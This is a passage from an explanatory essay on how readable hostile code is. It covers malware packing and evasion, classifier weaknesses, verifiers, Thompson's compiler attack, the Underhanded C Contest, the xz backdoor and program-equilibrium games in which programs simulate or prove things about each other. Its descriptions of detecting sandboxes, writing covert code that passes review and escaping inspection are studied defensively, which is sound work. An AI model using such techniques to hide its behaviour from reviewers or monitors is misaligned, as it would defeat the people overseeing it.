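Defenders can improve these odds by sharing a repaired tool, so that one company's eight hours help all the others. They can also use a generic unpacker, which doesn't depend on the details of one packer. But one of Botacin's respondents considered maintaining automated systems unsustainable in many cases, and another dismissed most automation tools because they don't cover variants.

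### Sorting and blocking files without reading them

Defenders can group similar files and read only one or two from each group. Calleja and colleagues cite a study that sorted 23.9 million samples into 17,700 families, an average of about 1,350 each. Reading one sample per family would divide the work by about 1,350, although versions within a family can behave differently.

Many duplicates still reach analysts. More than half of Botacin's respondents very often received variants of malware they had already analysed. Packing can also cause sorting errors. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of nine packers had produced a file, and it was almost never wrong. A system that groups packed files by surface features may therefore be grouping them by packer rather than by what the programs inside do.

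Reputation systems rate a file by its history, such as how many computers have it, when it first appeared and which website it came from. Server-side polymorphism can work against the attacker, because a file made for a single victim has no history. A harmless program that a small company compiled this morning also has no history, so a strict system would block it too. A more lenient system only warns the user, who may ignore the warning. In the attacks that Kaspersky studied, victims often followed the attacker's instructions to turn off their security software before they opened the file.

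Security software can also watch programs as they run and stop one that behaves like malware, for example by encrypting hundreds of documents in a row. This works however well the author has hidden the code, and one rule can cover many samples. Some of the analysts whom Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed in 2020 wrote such rules from sandbox runs. Detection is even easier when a careless author reuses a server, because, as Positive Technologies points out, defenders can recognise the new version by the address it contacts.

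Monitoring software can only observe a program's behaviour after the program starts, so the program may do some damage before it is detected. Attackers can also divide the work among several programs, use administration tools that come with Windows, or try to disable the software.

### Can a classifier judge a packed file unopened?

Scanners would save a lot of time if they could recognise packed malware without unpacking or running it. Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether they could, using a classifier that used 56,543 features of a file, such as its text strings, the sizes of its sections and short runs of bytes.

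The researchers first trained the classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs. It learned to treat packing as a sign of malice and wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs, compared with 2.6% of unpacked ones. In another test, the harmless training files used four of the packers and the malicious ones used the other five. When the researchers swapped the packers, the classifier was right at most 12.6% of the time, far worse than guessing.

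The classifier did much better when the harmless and malicious files used the same packer. Depending on the packer, it missed 3% to 9% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4% to 10% of the harmless programs. Packers evidently leave useful traces of the original program, such as the headers of files stored inside it. This may explain why packing made no clear difference to Dambra and colleagues' classifiers. But these traces may be unrelated to what the program does.

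A new packer can also remove the signals a classifier relies on. The researchers left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on files packed with it. Depending on the packer, the classifier wrongly flagged between 5% and 83% of harmless files. When they trained it on files from all nine packers and tested it on packed files from circulation, it missed about 42% of the malware. This is a serious weakness because malware authors often write their own packers.

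Finally, the researchers wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program with AES. At first the classifier still labeled 73% of these files correctly, mainly because the harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger. After the researchers removed file size and entropy and chose the remaining features from a balanced set of files, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance.

Commercial scanners had trouble with packed harmless files too. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with Themida and uploaded them to VirusTotal. More than ten products flagged 564 of them as malicious. Finding a Windows program packed with Themida is unusual, so some suspicion was reasonable. But software companies use Themida to protect their own products, which could trigger the same false alarms.

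Packing by itself is weak evidence of malice. In files that a security company collected from its customers, about 75% of the malware was packed, but so was up to half of the harmless software. If 100 of 10,000 files were malicious and half of the harmless ones were packed, about 75 malicious files and 4,950 harmless ones would be packed. Learning that a file is packed would then raise the chance that it is malicious from 1% to only 1.5%. The gap was even smaller in a 2014 study of web downloads that Aghakhani and colleagues cite, where 58% of the malware and 54% of the harmless software were packed.

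The choice of packer can be more informative, since that study found some packers only in malware. A malware author can switch to a packer that legitimate companies also use, but a scanner that can't identify the malware inside a heavily protected file may still flag the file because of its packer. This gives malware authors a reason to make packed files look unpacked. Many of the packed files in Mantovani and colleagues' collection looked that way.

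### Making the program's author do the work

Defenders can also require evidence that a program is safe before they let it run. With code signing, a developer attaches a digital signature that lets defenders check who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Defenders can stop trusting a developer whose signature turns up on malware. But a signature doesn't show that the code is harmless. The Stuxnet worm carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders added a backdoor to SolarWinds software before the company signed it and sent it to customers.

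An allow-list is stricter because only programs on it may run. It can stop an unknown program however well its author has hidden the code, so the half a million new malicious files a day matter much less. The list has to be kept up to date, which is easier for a cash machine than for a programmer's laptop. Attackers can get around it by exploiting a flaw in an approved program or by giving harmful instructions to one that runs scripts.

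A verifier examines the code itself and rejects any program it can't check. Google's Native Client, which let websites run machine code in the Chrome browser, worked this way. It divided a program into 32-byte blocks. No instruction could cross from one block into the next, and jumps to calculated addresses could land only at the start of a block. Under these rules, a simple linear sweep found every instruction that could run, so a program's author couldn't hide one instruction inside another. Native Client refused to run any program that broke the rules, even a harmless one.

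The Linux kernel does something similar with eBPF programs, small pieces of code that users can load into it. Its verifier follows the possible paths through a program, looks for unsafe uses of memory, and stops after a fixed amount of work. The loops that Ollivier and colleagues used to overwhelm symbolic execution would be little use here, because the kernel rejects any program that is too complicated to check.

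Verifiers can contain mistakes, and researchers have found ways past both of these. Verifiers also check only certain properties, so a program can use memory safely and still send a user's passwords to a thief, either immediately or on a set date such as 1 March 2027. The rules also have to suit the software people already use. If a verifier for ordinary Windows programs rejected all packed code, it would block up to half of the harmless programs too.

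## How far does the malware record apply to hostile code in general?

Studies of malware are a fairly good guide to ordinary Windows malware but a poor one to the hardest samples, which are the most likely to be missing from the studies. They help even less with hostile code that uses no anti-analysis techniques, where a reader can follow every line and still miss the attack. The malware studied also comes from a setting where programs usually run whether or not anyone has read them. If a reader can keep a program from running, its author has much less to gain from making it unreadable.

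### Malware that never reaches a collection

Researchers can study only malware that somebody has caught, and many include a file only if several antivirus products flag it. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues required three for their packer study, and Maffia and colleagues required ten for their yearly samples. *MalDICT* (2023), a group of malware datasets, gives a file a behaviour tag only if at least five unrelated products agree on the tag. The paper calls this threshold necessary for accuracy but acknowledges that it may bias the selection.

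This filter tends to make malware look easier to detect and read than it is. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020), the files that only a few products flag are probably the most important and difficult ones, so dropping them inflates a classifier's measured accuracy. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) warns that requiring half of the scanners to agree may exclude recently developed malicious apps. A threshold of only one or two scanners lets in harmless apps, and thresholds of three to six worked best in that study.

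Sample selection can also change the results in less predictable ways. Among the 2020 samples that started in Maffia and colleagues' sandbox, 6.2% used a packer that a standard tool recognized. The share was 24.5% in a second collection, which the researchers gathered over one month from mid-December 2020 and limited to 100 samples per family, giving small families more weight. The share of evasive samples hardly differed, at 40.4% in the first collection and 42.1% in the second. A figure for how much malware is packed is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how the samples were selected.

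Some collections make malware look harder than it usually is. *MOTIF* (2021) contains 3,095 samples from reports published between 2016 and the start of 2021, a considerable proportion of them from advanced attackers. *MOTIF* describes itself as a hard dataset and warns that it doesn't represent everyday malware. Yet because it draws on published reports, even this dataset can't include malware that nobody understood well enough to write about.

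### Tricks and paths that nobody counted

Maffia and colleagues' tool can't count undocumented techniques, which makes malware look easier to analyse than it is. Two older studies of the Anubis sandbox suggest that the method of detection affects how much evasion is found. One found techniques aimed at Anubis in only 0.03% of samples, but also reported that 12.45% quit without doing much. A later study by Lindorfer and colleagues compared how samples behaved in different environments and reported that 25.56% tried to evade Anubis. The two studies used different samples, so the method may explain only part of the gap.

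Samples that fail to run also make the share of evasive malware uncertain. Of Maffia and colleagues' 20,000 samples from 2020, 1,694 never started, and the 40.4% figure excludes them. The share for all 20,000 would be 37% if none of them was evasive and 45% if all of them were. Many were probably broken, so the true figure may be nearer 37%.

Any checks on a path that never runs also go uncounted, which again makes a sample look simpler than it is.

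The focus on Windows could skew the results in either direction. Results from Android suggest that packing can be harder to undo on other systems, while those from macOS suggest that it can be much rarer. Maffia and colleagues also left out some kinds of Windows file, such as .NET applications and installers.

These gaps matter most for conclusions about the worst case. A few more evasive samples in every hundred would barely change the description of a typical sample, but a single uncaught program that nobody could read would change the conclusion about how hard hostile code can be to read.

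### A compiler with clean source code

Hostile code doesn't have to be obfuscated. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack that leaves no trace in any source code. It starts with a compiler that contains two extra tests:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add a secret password to the result
    if source is the compiler itself:
        add both of these tests to the result
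    otherwise: translate source as usual
```

Thompson compiled this version once and installed the result as the official compiler. He could then delete both tests from the source code. Whenever somebody used the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source, the second test put both tests back, so the new compiler would also add the secret password to the login program.

The source of both programs is clean, so a reviewer could read all of it and find nothing wrong. Reverse engineering would still help, since the compiler's machine code contains the tests, but the reviewer would need a disassembler they could trust. Thompson pointed out that he could have attacked any program that handles other programs, and that such attacks get harder to detect at lower levels, down to the processor's microcode.

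*Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes on Thompson's lecture, reports that he actually carried out the attack inside his organisation. According to the notes, which rely on online comments, somebody discovered the attack because a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

### Code written to pass review

In Thompson's attack, the source code doesn't match the program that runs. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest have the harder task of writing source code that contains the attack and still looks innocent. Scott Craver (2016) writes in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* that the contest is in many ways the opposite of one for obfuscated code. Entries earn more points if they are short and readable, and if the malicious part could pass for an honest mistake.

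A crude entry could leave out one equals sign in the date program. In C, `today == anniversary` compares two numbers, but `today = anniversary` copies the second into the first, and the program treats the result as true. It would then print "Today is the day." every day. Many compilers warn about this mistake, so the entry wouldn't win.

In the 2015 challenge's scenario, two countries each want to check that the other is dismantling real nuclear warheads, but neither will show the other its measurements. They agree on a program that compares a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum with a reference and outputs only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a version that would sometimes output "yes" for a fake.

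Linus Åkesson won with about 60 lines. His program has two parts that use a number type called `float_t`, which is 8 bytes long in the first part and 4 bytes long in the second. When the first part passes the spectrum to the second, the second reads only the first half of it and misreads every value. A count of 10 becomes about 2.6, and a count of 1,000 becomes about 4.5, so a hundredfold difference nearly disappears. A country could remove most of the plutonium, add something else that shows up in the unread half, and still get a "yes".

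Unpacking and deobfuscation don't help here, because they recover the program that the author wrote, and the reviewer already has it. The reviewer needs a precise idea of what the program should do and a way to check whether it does that. For example, a tester could change only the second half of a spectrum and see that the answer stays the same. A disassembler might help too, because the machine code would show one function storing 8-byte numbers and another reading 4-byte ones.

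Even a reviewer who finds the error can't tell from the code whether it was deliberate. Åkesson writes in *Faking Fissile Material* that the goal was to write code that would pass review, with covert behaviour that could be explained away as a bug. An encrypted payload at least shows that somebody wanted to hide something, although the reason may be legitimate.

The contest doesn't show how often such code would fool reviewers, because the judges knew that every entry hid something. But real reviewers may not be well prepared. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sponsored that year's contest, and its *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* states that there were no standards for writing and reviewing arms-control software.

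### The xz backdoor

The attack on xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use, combined innocent-looking changes with ordinary obfuscation. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless improvements in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the library's overworked maintainer to hand over more control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

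Some of the later changes were readable. One, from another account that was probably part of the attack, added a way to choose the fastest version of a function when a program starts. It could have been a normal improvement, but the backdoor later depended on it. Another put a small typo in a test for a Linux security feature, so the test always failed and xz was built without the feature.

*The xz attack shell script* (2024) explains that the attacker compressed and encrypted the backdoor and hid it inside files that looked like test data. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for testing, so unreadable ones attracted no attention. The instructions for extracting the backdoor were in a build script that came with the released package but was missing from the public source repository. Once installed, the backdoor let the attacker run commands on some servers without logging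 in.

Andres Freund, a programmer, found the xz backdoor while investigating slow logins. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems in liblzma. He recorded the SSH server's execution with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two runs diverged. The backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools, but Freund, who is neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, still learned enough to warn others.

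The backdoored version had been out for 33 days, and few Linux systems had adopted it. The backdoor's effect on speed and memory made Freund suspicious, and only then did he need the methods of malware analysis. A faster backdoor with fewer bugs might have gone undetected for much longer.

Language models may be able to catch such changes earlier. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on compiled versions of the library from before and after the attack. GPT-5 flagged the new version as malicious from summaries of the differences. The smaller GPT-5 mini missed the attack when it used its own summaries but caught it when it used GPT-5's. This was a single, famous attack that the models may have learned about in training, so the result doesn't show how they would do on a new one.

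### When the reader can refuse

A malware author often wins if the reader gives up, because the victim may run the program anyway. Allow-lists and verifiers prevent this by blocking any program they can't approve. Game theorists have studied a setting where programs can apply the same rule to each other. In 2004, Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs before it acts.

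The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect and get 1.

Programs that can read each other have a better option. CliqueBot, for example, cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3, and a player who switches to anything else gets at most 1. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this cooperation is fragile, because two slightly different versions of CliqueBot would defect against each other.

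DupocBot is more flexible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a program that searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though it seems circular for each to cooperate only if it can prove that the other will.

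Obfuscation is a bad strategy against DupocBot. If a program would cooperate but its author has made it too complicated for a proof to fit within the limit, DupocBot defects and the program gets 0. Making the program defect as well would raise its score only to 1, while a readable program that cooperates gets 3. Innocent-looking code doesn't help either, because DupocBot defects without a proof that the program will cooperate.

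Refusing programs that are hard to read excludes some honest ones. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. They therefore study programs that simulate their opponents. One such program, by Oesterheld, cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is 10%, a program that always defects against it gets 1.4 points on average, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

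Malware often detects simulation because a sandbox has to imitate a whole computer, including its clock and hardware. A program in one of these games may have no way to detect simulation. In Cooper and colleagues' main design, a program's only inputs are the other programs and lists of random numbers. The simulator removes some numbers from the start of a list that all the programs share, and the rest of the list looks just as random.

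In practice, programs may know much less about each other. Duclaux and colleagues studied games in which each program receives only partial information about its opponent. With no information, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible.

### Which conditions carry over

Program games share some conditions with the malware contest but not the ones that reward malware authors most.

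| Condition in the malware contest | In program games |
|---|---|
| An author can make a program very hard to analyse | Holds |
| The reader has limited time or computing power | Holds |
| An unread program usually gets what it wants | Fails if the other program defects by default |
| Stalling helps the author | Fails if the rules treat a program that never finishes as defecting |
| A program can detect that it is being tested | Fails in Cooper and colleagues' main design |
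| Part of the program can stay on a server | Fails, because players submit whole programs |
| The author gains nothing by being understood | Fails when both players gain from cooperating |

The rule about programs that never finish comes from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), which allows it as an alternative to admitting only programs that are sure to finish. The last row depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player will lose if the opponent can predict their next move.

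Results about how a technique affects an analysis tool should carry over to program games. If a few short loops keep a tool from exploring every path, they will do so no matter who wrote them. Figures for how much malware is packed or evasive don't carry over, because they reflect what was worthwhile for malware authors. Authors whose programs may be refused have a reason to write simpler code, while those who gain more from secrecy than criminals do might go well beyond the moderate protection typical of malware.

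Refusal also works only if the reader sees the code that will run. The results in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) assume that each side can fully see the other's true procedures. Thompson's compiler broke that assumption, and so did the xz package, whose build script differed from the public source.

Linux packagers could have refused the new version of xz, but they had no obvious reason to. A strict rule against files that nobody can read would have kept out the backdoor, along with the legitimate test files that a compression library needs.
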